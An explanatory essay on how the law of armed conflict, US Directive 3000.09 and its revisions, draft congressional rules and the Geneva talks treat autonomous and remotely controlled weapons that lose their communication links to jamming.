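The law of armed conflict binds the people who plan, order and carry out attacks, whatever weapon they use, and has no rule about radio links. Most of its rules on targeting are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia, Ukraine and China are parties. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, though it accepts the basic principles as binding on every state.

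The principle of distinction allows attacks on enemy fighters and military objects but never on civilians. Proportionality rules out an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rules on precautions require planners to take all feasible steps to check that a target is military and to minimize civilian harm in their choice of weapons and methods.

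Article 57 of the protocol also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack, even one already under way, "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military, that it has special protection (as an ambulance does), or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. A pilot with a clear picture and a working command link can do this until the last moments of a dive. Jamming can cut off the picture that would reveal the mistake, the command link needed to stop the attack, or both.

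### The duty to cancel an attack that nobody can see or stop

On a narrow reading, the duty lapses when nobody can perform it. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty extends only to people who have the authority and the practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack. An operator who has lost both links cannot stop the attack or see new information that would require stopping it. An artillery crew is in the same position once it has fired, and states do not regard shells as unlawful for that reason.

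A wider reading applies from the decision to launch. On this reading, a commander who expects jamming around the target knows that nobody will be able to stop the weapon, and must plan for that by choosing another weapon, another time or a tighter limit on the search. Taken to its extreme, the argument would require someone to be able to stop every weapon until impact. This would outlaw artillery and fire-and-forget missiles, a ban states have never accepted.

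A force could also apply the duty through the weapon's software, because Article 57 does not specify to whom the mistake must become apparent. A jammed drone may still detect a red cross on a van that its operator can no longer see. The law places duties on people, not machines, so the sensible reading is that a force should program a weapon to break off when it detects a protected object, if the software can do so reliably. The force would remain responsible if the software failed.

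The narrow and wide readings conflict less than they first appear to, because they mostly concern different people. The narrow reading is convincing for an operator whose link has just failed, and the wide one for a commander choosing a weapon beforehand. The wide reading hardly needs the duty to cancel, since the rules on precautions already govern that choice. The remaining dispute is over how long a decision made at launch can stand without anyone checking it. Fifteen seconds after a pilot locks on to a parked truck, the decision still rests on a recent observation, but nine hours after a crew launches a Harpy, it rests largely on a forecast.

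The cases are harder when only part of the link works. An operator who has only the video feed may see a bus pull up beside the target but be unable to turn the weapon away. The narrow reading excuses the operator for that strike, but if more drones are on their way and can still be controlled, someone must stop them. An operator who has only the command link could call off the attack but has no new reason to. If the last picture showed a bus approaching, though, it would be difficult to argue that nothing had become apparent.

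Losing the link also changes the proportionality calculation. Suppose that a bus with 30 passengers crosses a junction every 20 minutes and spends 30 seconds inside the area a weapon would destroy. A weapon that arrives at a random moment, with nobody watching, has a 2.5% chance of hitting the bus. An operator with a steady link can wait for the bus to pass, and is too late to avoid it only if it enters the area in the last 1.4 seconds of the dive, based on the earlier estimate of the delay. That has about a 0.1% chance of happening. If every hit killed everyone aboard, 100 attacks would kill an average of 75 passengers without a link and three or four with one.

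These figures are invented, and lawyers do not settle proportionality by arithmetic, but a commander who expects to lose contact has to weigh the first figure, not the second. An attack on a single supply truck at that junction might therefore be lawful only with a link, while an attack on a bridge at three in the morning might be lawful with or without one.

The same reasoning applies to the choice of weapon. A commander who has a fibre-optic drone within range of the target would need a good reason to send a radio-controlled drone that jamming is likely to cut off. A unit with no cable left would not be held to this standard, because the law requires only feasible precautions.

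### Directive 3000.09 on lost communications

American forces must also follow Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The 2023 version requires people who authorise or operate these weapons to comply with the law of war as well, so a strike that meets the directive can still be illegal.

The Department of Defense's original 2012 directive addressed jamming in a rule for semi-autonomous weapons carried on or built into unmanned platforms. Designers had to ensure that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", such a weapon would not select and attack a target unless an authorised person had already selected it. A drone that lost contact with its operator after locking on to a truck could finish its attack, but one that lost contact before then could not choose a target itself.

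That rule is missing from the 2023 reissue, and writers who quote it as current policy are quoting a cancelled document. Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, reviewed the new text clause by clause and marked the changes he thought most significant. He does not mention the deletion, although he led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive.

He may have thought the change made little difference, and there is a good case for that view. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still limits it to targets an operator has selected. A drone designed to start choosing its own targets when its link fails therefore has an autonomous mode, and under the 2023 text any weapon with such a mode normally needs approval from senior officials. The 2012 rule was not absolute either, since the same officials could approve a weapon that did not meet it.

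But the deletion removed the only explicit rule for designers of semi-autonomous drones on what must not happen when communications fail. They now have to infer this from a definition and a review procedure. The definition depends on how the weapon is "intended" to work, which leaves room for argument about a drone whose software could select targets but whose makers say that ability is unused.

### The duty to stop or ask

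The 2023 text keeps the more general safeguard, which requires the Department of Defense to have sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". If the link is down, the weapon cannot obtain that input, so it must terminate the engagement.

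The rule applies when a weapon cannot stay within its limits. Losing contact does not necessarily cause that, so the weapon need not break off every time the link fails. Suppose a commander sends a swarm with approval to hunt tanks for 30 minutes within 5 km of a crossroads, and jamming cuts the link after 10 minutes. The swarm may continue for the other 20 minutes. If the commander had made contact with an operator one of the limits, the swarm would have to break off at once. The directive lets the commander decide whether to set that limit.

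The limit on area is new, as the 2012 rule covered only time. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon can no longer field an autonomous weapon with no limits on time and geography. However, the directive sets no maximum for either, so a nine-hour patrol would comply if the commander intended nine hours. False satellite signals could also defeat the limit on area, as they can any geofence.

Burak Oktenli thinks his proposal to restore a weapon's permissions slowly, described earlier, already fits this policy. He writes for the Modern War Institute that a newer Pentagon testing manual requires trials under electronic attack and in degraded states. In his view, the rules still lack a standard requirement to record which permissions a weapon holds at each moment of such a trial. This looks like a real gap, because a weapon could pass a test by hitting nothing it shouldn't have, even if it had regained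 permission to attack several times while its link was cutting in and out.

The directive also does not require a weapon to abort its mission at every sign of interference. It lists jamming, spoofing and degraded communications among the causes of failure, and Human Rights Watch (2023) treats that list as an acknowledgement of the risks in such weapons. But under the same definition, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, and expressly does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. A commander who thinks too many lives would be lost if jamming gave the enemy a safe zone can rely on that wording.

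### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

The directive sets out how to get approval for a weapon that selects its own targets. Three senior officials must agree before formal development, and three must agree again before the weapon enters service. Neither version of the directive bans autonomous weapons. Horowitz, who was then in charge of the policy, told reporters when the 2023 version came out that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. The directive also does not always require a human in the loop, although Horowitz has complained that people believe it does.

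The central standard of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires every weapon it covers to be designed so that people can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, this means broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control. A 2018 US government paper quoted by the Service calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level of judgement differs between weapons and situations.

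Under that interpretation, a commander who sends a munition into one valley for two hours to destroy radars may have exercised enough judgement before launch, even if nobody can contact it afterwards. A pilot who watches a truck until the last second of a dive also meets the standard. The drafters wanted that flexibility, and a fixed rule would suit a ship's defensive gun badly. But the phrase gives engineers almost no help in deciding what a weapon should do when its link fails.

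Several of the changes between the two versions matter when an enemy is jamming.

| Subject | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform loses its link | Must not attack targets that no person has selected | No specific rule; a weapon with an autonomous mode normally needs senior approval |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
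| What testing and training must achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon works as intended | "Provide sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Supervised defensive weapons that skip senior approval | At staffed bases and on board crewed platforms | Also remote weapons on a network, and weapons defending uncrewed vehicles |
| Waiver of senior approval in an urgent need | At the joint request of three officials | At the request of any one of four |

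The change in the fourth row has received too little attention. As Scharre explains, under the old wording people stayed beside the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The new wording lets a force put a supervised weapon on an uncrewed boat, with its supervisors elsewhere, without asking senior officials first. These weapons may attack only objects, such as missiles and vehicles, not people. But if the supervisors reach the boat by radio, jamming can leave them unable to switch the weapon off.

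A boat that kept firing after jamming cut off its supervisors arguably would not qualify for the exemption, because the definition of a supervised weapon requires that its supervisors be able to stop it. Designers could meet the definition by making the boat stop firing when it loses contact, but an attacker could then disable its weapons by jamming it. The directive does not specify which risk designers should accept.

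The waiver lets the Deputy Secretary of Defense skip senior approval in cases of urgent military need. A war in which jamming was defeating American drones would be an obvious time to use it. Under the 2012 text, a waiver could not remove the legal review in the approval process. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exception, although a separate paragraph still requires legal reviews when the Pentagon buys or modifies a weapon. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

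### The revision ordered in June 2026

President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June 2026. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews of the policy after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. The memorandum's stated aims include removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

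A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona, a Marine Corps combat veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with six questions. Gallego (2026) wanted to know:

- how the new directive would prevent friendly fire
- whether the Pentagon had assessed if adversaries might use incidents with autonomous weapons to undermine American access to allied territory
- how it was balancing rapid adoption against the danger that an enemy would manipulate a weapon into killing friendly troops or civilians
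- what safeguards protected civilians in host countries
- whether allies had received briefings about autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory
- which staff were working on preventing and responding to civilian harm

He asked for answers by 26 June. None of the questions mentions lost communications, but the third is closely related, because jamming and spoofing are two of the simplest ways to manipulate a weapon. The second looks far-sighted after a year in which stray Ukrainian drones strained relations along NATO's Baltic border.

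The 90 days ran out on 3 September. No published revision had surfaced by early December, so the 2023 directive's rule on lost communications is still the latest publicly known. The Pentagon may have finished a revision without releasing it. By law it must notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days, but notifying them does not make the change public.

### The Senate's proposed rules

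The US Senate Armed Services Committee completed a draft defence bill for 2027 on 10 June (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which Liang notes has never been clearly defined, and adds specific requirements. Autonomous weapons would have to allow human operators to supervise them, include a method of intervention or termination, have fail-safes that enable manual control, and give their controllers adequate monitoring data.

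The effect of these requirements depends on whether they apply to a weapon's design or to its use in combat. A munition with a good radio and a stop button would meet all of them on a test range but none of them over a jammed target. If Congress meant them to apply only to design, the bill would change little for a force fighting a near-peer adversary. If Congress meant them to apply in combat, the bill would rule out most autonomous attacks beyond the reach of a reliable link, even though it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The design reading fits the rest of the bill better, but a sentence on lost communications, like the one in the 2012 directive, would remove the doubt.

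Two other provisions address errors that no one observes. Weapons would have to record the data and logic behind each target selection, and the Pentagon would maintain a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Both would be useful after trials and after attacks by weapons that return. They would help much less when a munition loses its link and then explodes, because the explosion usually destroys its records.

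When Liang wrote in the summer, it was uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the bill. The House committee's shorter version would instruct the Pentagon to update its own directive, taking many of the same issues into account, and would leave more of the details to the department.

### Five seconds without a link

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to go further and require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal attack. The figure falls within the three to seven seconds the group thinks people need to understand a scene. The group calls five seconds a minimum that does not guarantee good oversight. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, provided Congress was notified. Defensive systems that must act without delay, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles, would be exempt.

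Five seconds is easy to define when the operator has a live picture. When the link has failed, the rule could mean at least three things:

- **The weapon waits, then attacks.** It finds a target, allows five seconds for a veto and carries on if none arrives. A veto cannot arrive over a dead link, so this adds a delay in which a munition at 100 km/h flies 139 metres and nobody decides anything.
- **The operator takes the five seconds before launch.** This adds nothing, because a commander planning a mission already has far longer than that. The operator would also be considering a kind of target in an area, not the object the weapon eventually finds.
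- **Silence counts as refusal.** The weapon may not attack unless a person has had five seconds with its chosen target. This preserves a real decision, but it prevents autonomous attacks wherever the enemy can break the link.

The third meaning best fits the purpose of the group, which describes the rule as limiting fully autonomous functions to semi-autonomous ones, with full autonomy as an exception for particular missions. Under jamming, then, the waiver would matter more than the five seconds. A commander in a war with a near-peer might need a waiver for most missions, so full autonomy would hardly be an exception. Notifying Congress would at least leave a record of how often waivers were used.

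The group considers jammed environments the strongest military argument for autonomy, but also the place where the lack of a human fail-safe is most dangerous. Its proposal does not specify how the five-second clock should work when the link is down. The simplest fix would be to start the clock only when a current picture of the proposed target reaches the operator, and to treat a lost or frozen picture as no decision.

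That repair would require the weapon's camera to recognise targets from far enough away. If a jammer breaks the link 300 metres from the target, and pictures and orders together take 0.4 seconds to travel, a munition flying at 100 km/h must propose its target at least 450 metres out. One Ukrainian manufacturer complained in 2025 that drone cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. If a camera could do so at exactly 500 metres, the operator would have less than two seconds to spare beyond the minimum. The weapon could not lawfully attack without a waiver if the camera were slightly worse or the jammer slightly stronger.

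### The Geneva talks

Any American rule would bind only American forces. Since 2014, states have discussed international rules in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block an agreement.

The International Committee of the Red Cross has pressed for a binding treaty since 2021. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and situations of use, as well as enough human supervision to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. If jamming cuts the link, a weapon could meet the supervision requirement only by deactivating itself, or perhaps by having so little time left to run that nobody could have usefully intervened anyway.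 The Red Cross position is therefore close to the wide reading of the duty to cancel, but adds fixed limits that a commander could not relax.

The treaty's members met in November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating such rules. According to Jurist, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding agreement. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already governs autonomous weapons.

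*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed during the final night. Under the text at about two in the morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

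The resulting mandate gives a group of government experts until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. Løvold, who plainly sympathises with the treaty's supporters, says it has no clear content, and the agreed wording does not commit anyone to a rule on supervision or deactivation. The Swiss presidency of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The Red Cross said it regretted the failure to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate, and repeated its call for rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

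Russia is right that distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to a jammed drone as they do to a shell, and that a reckless launch is unlawful without a new treaty. But existing law does not specify how long a weapon may search after its last contact with a person, or how large an area it may cover. Two commanders could both apply Article 57 in good faith, and one might let a munition search for nine hours without a link while the other allowed no more than 20 seconds.

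## Does jamming make autonomous weapons necessary?

The law leaves commanders to decide how long a weapon may search without contact, and some officials and analysts argue that jamming will force them to use that freedom. Their argument has four premises:

1. A near-peer adversary will cut the links to drones when operators most need them.
2. No countermeasure will preserve enough of those links.
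3. Without a link, only weapons that select their own targets are still useful.
4. A person's judgment before launch can replace the ability to intervene afterwards.

If all four are true, a force facing a near-peer needs such weapons and may acceptably use them.

General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, asserted the first premise in September 2026 when he said that American forces must assume they will be "jammed across the spectrum" (Harper 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*). Swope (2024), in *Bring on the unstoppable rise of thinking war machines*, states the first three premises most fully. He expects "no silver bullet" against jamming and writes that "there will be times when the jammers win". Horowitz calls autonomous weapons "increasingly critical" for a war in the Indo-Pacific. Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary,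 defends the fourth premise in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

### How much of the link has to survive

In Ukraine, jamming has mostly been local and intermittent, and many crews have kept a usable picture. This is good evidence against the idea that a near-peer will black out a whole theatre. It is weaker evidence against the first premise, because a jammer beside the target can still break the link in the last minute of a flight, when the operator needs it most. Caine's remark is also advice on what to prepare for, so it can be sound even if links survive much of the time.

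Swope argues that because jammers and countermeasures keep overtaking each other, human control "can never be assured, even mission to mission". He concludes that the military must limit direct control by operators. But uncertainty about the link justifies only a fallback for missions on which it fails, not giving up control on the others. Swope seems to accept this when he discusses specific weapons. He praises the Bullfrog, an American counter-drone system, and recommends similar designs with two modes, one that keeps a human in the loop and a fully autonomous one used only where conditions call for it.

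How much data the link must carry depends on the operator's task. According to C4ISRNET's *To understand autonomous weapons think about electronic warfare* (2018), the Pentagon's research agency DARPA designed CODE, its programme for drones working together in jammed airspace, on the assumption that a link with a low data rate would survive, perhaps enough for snapshots. If live video needs 2,000 kilobits a second and the drone sends only 20 over the same bandwidth, the receiver can tolerate jamming 100 times as strong, by the earlier calculation of processing gain. A 160-kilobit still picture would then take eight seconds to arrive.

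An operator could select a parked missile launcher from that picture and send back a short order to attack it, but could not protect a moving bus, since a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h covers 111 metres in eight seconds. A thin link can therefore still let a person choose the target even when it is too slow for last-second intervention. This weakens the argument that jamming makes it necessary for weapons to choose targets themselves.

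Swope could reply that the enemy will learn to block low-bandwidth links too, and sometimes that will be true. So the second premise holds for some missions, but nobody can say in advance which ones.

### What a weapon can do without a link

Swope writes that if remotely operated machines "are cut off, they do not work", which is true of a basic first-person-view drone but not of most of the weapons that a force could send instead.

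| Target | What can reach it despite jamming |
|---|---|
| A bridge, runway or depot | A weapon that flies to a fixed point |
| A vehicle the operator saw before the link failed | A drone that has locked on to it |
| Anything within cable range | A fibre-optic drone |
| A bunker or dug-in gun that nobody has located | A drone that searches, then returns to contact for a decision |
| A moving launcher that nobody has located, deep inside a jammed area | Among drones, only one that selects its own target |

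The necessity argument is about the last row, which matters because a near-peer's most dangerous weapons include missiles on trucks that hide, fire and drive away.

After the 1991 war with Iraq, the United States developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, to find mobile ballistic missile launchers. According to Work, it could fly 70 miles, search 62 square miles and destroy whatever matched its library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. Pentagon leaders feared it would attack the wrong objects, a danger that grew the longer and more widely it searched. A data link would have let a person check its targets, but the link would have added to the cost and given the enemy something to attack.

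The case for needing LOCAAS was about as strong as it could be for any weapon, and the Pentagon still turned it down. Supporters of autonomous weapons can fairly answer that target recognition has improved since and that the United States was not then fighting a near-peer. Its rejection does show that a gap in what drones can do isn't enough to make an autonomous weapon necessary. A commander may be able to send a crewed aircraft, wait for the launcher to reveal its position by firing, or accept the gap. Whether these alternatives are acceptable depends on the war, and Swope and Horowitz argue in general terms without comparing the alternatives.

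### Commander's intent for machines

Matthew Corbett, the army officer quoted earlier on what drones need from their operators, has proposed making cut-off drones more useful by giving them a version of a commander's intent. In the US Army, a commander's intent states the result the commander wants and the key tasks for achieving it, so that soldiers who lose contact can work out for themselves what to do next. Corbett's article appears as *Commander's Intent for Machines* in Modern War Institute's *MWI Autonomy Papers 2* (2026).

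His example in the Modern War Institute article is a unit hunting for important enemy equipment:

1. Before launch, the unit loads a list of the equipment it wants to find, in order of importance, and the areas to search.
2. Jamming cuts off the drones, which fall back on those tasks and visit the areas in turn.
3. A drone's software recognises something on the list and works out its map position from the drone's own estimated position.
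4. The drone flies back towards its operator until the link returns, then reports the position so that artillery can fire. The operator gives it a new task.

In this example, the drone searches without contact but does not attack, so the proposal is better evidence against the third premise than for it.

A drone that finds a launcher 10 km inside the jammed area needs six minutes to fly out at 100 km/h and report it. If the launcher leaves at 40 km/h, it can be 4 km away when the report arrives and 8 km away by the time the drone has flown back to the site. A dug-in gun will still be there, but the drone must know its position accurately. A heading error of one degree over 10 km puts the reported position about 175 metres off, so shells could hit a neighbouring farm. Corbett says that the techniques exist separately but that no single military drone combines them. He also reports no research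 that combines navigation without GPS and target recognition in this way.

A deeper weakness in the analogy with soldiers is that armies teach intent for the moment when the key tasks stop making sense. Corbett concentrates on the tasks themselves because they are the easiest part of an intent to turn into instructions for a machine. A platoon ordered to destroy a gun so that a convoy can cross a bridge will reconsider if it finds that the bridge has collapsed. A drone with "find the gun" on its list will keep looking. On a reconnaissance flight, this only wastes battery power. If a commander listed "destroy the gun" instead, people might die for a purpose that no longer existed, and the drone would be an ordinary autonomous weapon, even if it had been better briefed. Corbett leaves such strike tasks to existing policy.

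### Whether a decision at launch is enough

To deal with the loss of contact, Work would place human judgment at the start of an attack. He argues that a weapon's selection of a target meets the standard of appropriate human judgment in Directive 3000.09 if it follows directly from a person's deliberate decision to carry out a lawful attack. The weapon may then finish the sequence alone. He gives the example of an American bomb that releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles. Each munition finds its own vehicle within seconds, and supervising them all would take 40 operators. He warns that requiring such supervision could push commanders back to unguided weapons, which may do more harm to bystanders. In the Second World War, half of the American bombs dropped on Germany landed more than 3,300 feet from their targets.

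Horowitz makes the same case with an imagined air-to-air missile whose software looks for an enemy aircraft. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile. Nobody can override it after launch, but both are accountable, as they would be with a radar-guided missile today. In a harder example, an uncrewed aircraft hunts enemy bombers on its own, and the commander who sent it on the mission is accountable for what it does.

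This is a good reply to people who say that nobody would be responsible. In his research paper *Navigating the Minefield*, US Army colonel Bell (2025) calls that worry a "responsibility gap", in which the programmer, the commander and the manufacturer could each blame the others. His solution is close to Horowitz's, since he holds the commander who authorises the weapon ultimately accountable.

But being accountable for a weapon is different from controlling it. If a bus stops beside the target two hours after launch, the commander is still responsible for the strike, but that responsibility does not protect the passengers. Accountability also requires someone to find out what the weapon hit, which may never happen if the weapon sends back no video.

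In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), an army lawyer, tries to define "meaningful human control" without requiring a communications link. He compares four organisations' definitions and finds that all but CNAS's require some ability to intervene. He considers this requirement too narrow and inconsistent with what states already do. By his definition, control is generally meaningful if a person can "understand and shape" what the system brings about.

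His definition lets a decision at launch count as control, but it also suggests that this control ends when the commander can no longer foresee what will happen. A commander can foresee fairly well what 40 small munitions will do over a column of tanks in the next few seconds, but not what a loitering munition will find in a valley over the next nine hours.

Work's own principles imply the same limit. They require anyone who authorises an attack to know enough about the surroundings, including whether non-combatants are present, and that knowledge becomes outdated. They also require commanders to act on evidence that a weapon is not behaving as intended. If the weapon is out of contact, that evidence will probably arrive after the explosion, if at all, and the commander can then only stop the next launch.

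People in contact with their weapons also make terrible mistakes. Work cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, and people had made most of those errors. Swope adds that software does not seek revenge. These are fair reasons not to treat a working link as a guarantee of sound decisions. But to defend the fourth premise, supporters would need evidence that software alone makes fewer errors than people do in the same places, and the Afghan figures do not include that comparison.

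### The same facts on both sides

Americans for Responsible Innovation grants that lost communications make the strongest case for autonomy, since a weapon that can act alone continues its mission while one that can't goes "inert". But it objects that autonomy is valuable in the same conditions where AI is most fragile, operators trust it too readily, and no person can step in. It concludes that the cases for and against full autonomy are "built from the same set of facts".

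*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Dong and colleagues, 2025) also lists poor reliability in unfamiliar surroundings, unexpected escalation and the erosion of human oversight among the risks of AI-powered weapons. Scharre argues in CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that autonomous weapons carry a qualitatively different degree of risk from semi-autonomous ones, because a failure could have far greater consequences.

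The three dangers on the Americans for Responsible Innovation list do not apply equally to a jammed weapon. The lack of anyone who can step in is a direct result of losing the link. Over-trust requires an operator receiving the machine's advice, so when the link is dead, over-trust can affect only the decision to launch. Fragile software is related to jamming only indirectly. Jamming a radio does not make a camera worse at recognising a tank, but an enemy able to jam the link will probably also use decoys and smoke, and may have studied a captured weapon to learn what fools it.

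That connection is weakest where few other things could be mistaken for the target. In 1979 the US Navy fielded CAPTOR, a mine anchored in deep water that listened for submarines. It ignored surface ships and was designed to release a torpedo without human approval when it detected a hostile submarine. Work rates its risk of a mistaken attack as extremely low, because there were no civilians under the sea and friendly submarines knew where the mines were. Horowitz's rule of thumb is that autonomy is easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield. He considers ships and aircraft easier cases, and autonomous tanks and individual people harder ones.

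The group's argument is therefore strong for fighting on land among civilians and much weaker for submarines in deep water. The necessity argument is strongest in places like the western Pacific, where distances rule out cable and strain radio links, and many of the targets would be warships or military aircraft. It is weaker in a town, where the software's task is hardest and cable or a short lock-on may often be available instead. Even at sea and in the air, the presence of merchant ships and airliners makes it harder to avoid civilians than in the deep water where CAPTOR was meant to operate.

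### What jamming rewards

If a weapon needs an operator's approval while the link works but may choose its own targets once the link fails, the enemy can end human oversight by jamming the link. It would not normally want to do this near its own tanks. But it might if the area is full of decoys that a person would recognise, or if a mistaken attack on civilians would embarrass the side that launched the weapon. Scharre, quoted by Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls the manipulation of a predictable weapon "behavioral hacking".

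If the weapon instead stops when jammed, the enemy gets the safe zone discussed earlier. Designers can avoid part of this dilemma by giving the weapon the same permissions with or without a link.

| What the weapon does when jammed | What the enemy gains by jamming |
|---|---|
| Starts choosing its own targets | Nobody can spot a decoy or call off a mistake |
| Stops attacking | Protection for everything near the jammer |
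| Finishes only an attack that a person has already approved | Protection for targets that nobody has approved yet; nobody can call off a mistake |

Under the third rule, the enemy still has reasons to jam, but jamming cannot give the weapon a freedom that its commander withheld. The rule also gives the attacker a reason to get approvals early, while the link is good. An impatient commander could abuse this by approving targets on poor evidence.

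In the longer term, autonomous weapons could also lead to more jamming. Swope predicts that once Russia and China have them, they will be more willing to jam as much of the spectrum as possible, because their own weapons won't need it. He offers this as a reason for the United States to build autonomous weapons, but the same logic would apply to American forces. At present, an army that jams heavily also grounds many of its own drones, which gives it some reason for restraint. Autonomy would weaken that reason for each side that adopted it. The first premise would become truer partly because armies had acted on it, and operators who still supervised their weapons by radio would lose contact more often.

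Nobody has observed this spiral, and armies are unlikely to jam without limit because they would still need radio to talk to their troops. But Swope leaves out the risk. He treats jamming as a fact that weapons must adapt to, although he also predicts that weapons will change how much jamming there is.

### Attacks that nobody can recall

A commander may want to stop an attack for reasons unrelated to the target. If a force launches 20 munitions an hour, each able to search for nine hours, and none has yet found a target, 180 will be in the air when a ceasefire begins. With a 30-minute limit on searching, there would be ten. If both sides agreed on the time of the ceasefire far enough in advance, the force can stop launching nine hours before it. But a president who cancels a retaliatory strike because the report that prompted it was false cannot give that much notice.

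Bell proposes that weapons should generally not attack when communications fail completely. He would allow exceptions only in situations that commanders had vetted beforehand, within strict limits on time and area, and with fail-safes such as returning to base or self-deactivation. A time limit set before launch works as a crude recall order that jamming cannot block.

Recalling a drone by radio is also more practical under jamming than it might seem, because the order can be a very short message. Spreading it over a band a million times wider than its data need would give a processing gain of 60 dB. In the earlier free-space example, with a 10-watt jammer beside the target and the operator 11 km away, the drone could receive the order until it was about 35 metres from the jammer. Spreading the signal this much means sending the data slowly, so the order might take ten seconds or more to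 arrive. That would be too slow to save a bus, but fast enough for most political decisions to recall the drone. Hills, a much stronger jammer or an overloaded receiver could still block the order, and the drone would have to authenticate it.

Such a receiver would add cost, and Work is right that any link is a possible weakness. But even where jamming justifies letting a weapon choose its target without contact, it does not justify building one that cannot receive an order to stop. Russia apparently built the Molniyas it sent to Zaporizhzhia this way, without antennas.

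The danger is greatest in a crisis, before either side has decided on war. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, argue that autonomous weapons will spread, feed an arms race, and make crises less stable and more likely to escalate. Their argument is a forecast based on the Cold War and the use of remotely controlled systems. Lost communications would make it more plausible. For example, if an American munition out of contact sank a Chinese patrol boat, China could not tell whether the United States had ordered the attack, and the United States might not know it had happened.

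*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, as a forum for states to share information about deploying systems that use machine learning. Washington could use this forum to tell Beijing that the sinking was a mistake. To be convincing, Washington would need a record of what the munition had done, which it would not have if the munition sent no data back.

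### The submarine comparison

Bell looks for guidance in the history of submarines. At the start of the First World War, "cruiser rules" required warships to stop and search merchant ships and see to the crew's safety before sinking them. A submarine had to surface to do this, which left it exposed. In February 1915 Germany declared the waters around Britain a war zone and began sinking Allied merchant ships without warning. The sinking of the liner Lusitania that May killed more than 1,100 civilians. Germany limited its submarine attacks for a time after the outcry, then resumed unrestricted attacks in 1917.

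Submarines and drones are both easier to defeat when they have to check their targets. A submarine that surfaced to inspect a ship risked being rammed or shot at, and a jammer can stop a drone that has to consult its operator. Germany argued military necessity, as supporters of autonomous weapons do now. Treaties between the wars tried to restore the cruiser rules. The United States had supported them, but fought an unrestricted submarine campaign against Japan in the Second World War.

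Bell concludes that states under pressure abandon inconvenient rules and that vague rules do not survive a useful new weapon. Both conclusions are persuasive as predictions, and they make it likely that a country losing drones to jamming will let its weapons choose targets, whatever it promised in peacetime. They don't show that doing so would be right, or even wise. The German decision of 1917 helped bring the United States into the war and so contributed to Germany's defeat. The campaign against Japan drew less condemnation, which Bell attributes to its closer connection to military objectives. The two campaigns are poor evidence that acting out of necessity is always a mistake, or that claiming necessity is always an excuse.

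The comparison fails in an important way, because every submarine had a captain who could recognise a liner through the periscope and hold his fire, even though Germany's policy didn't require him to. Nobody can do that for a munition that has lost its link. A commander who orders a weapon to attack whatever it finds in an area is more like the German government, which decided in advance that any Allied merchant ship in the war zone was a target. A commander who limits the weapon to air-defence radars or warships is acting more defensibly than Germany did, since those are military objects.

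Land mines, another of Bell's cases, are more like a jammed weapon, because nobody is present when they go off and nobody can call them back. They also weaken the prediction that attempts to restrict useful weapons always fail. CNAS (2021) says early efforts to control submarines, air-delivered weapons, exploding bullets and poison gas had mixed results, and the record on mines is mixed too. Bell counts 164 states that have adopted the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, each citing military need.
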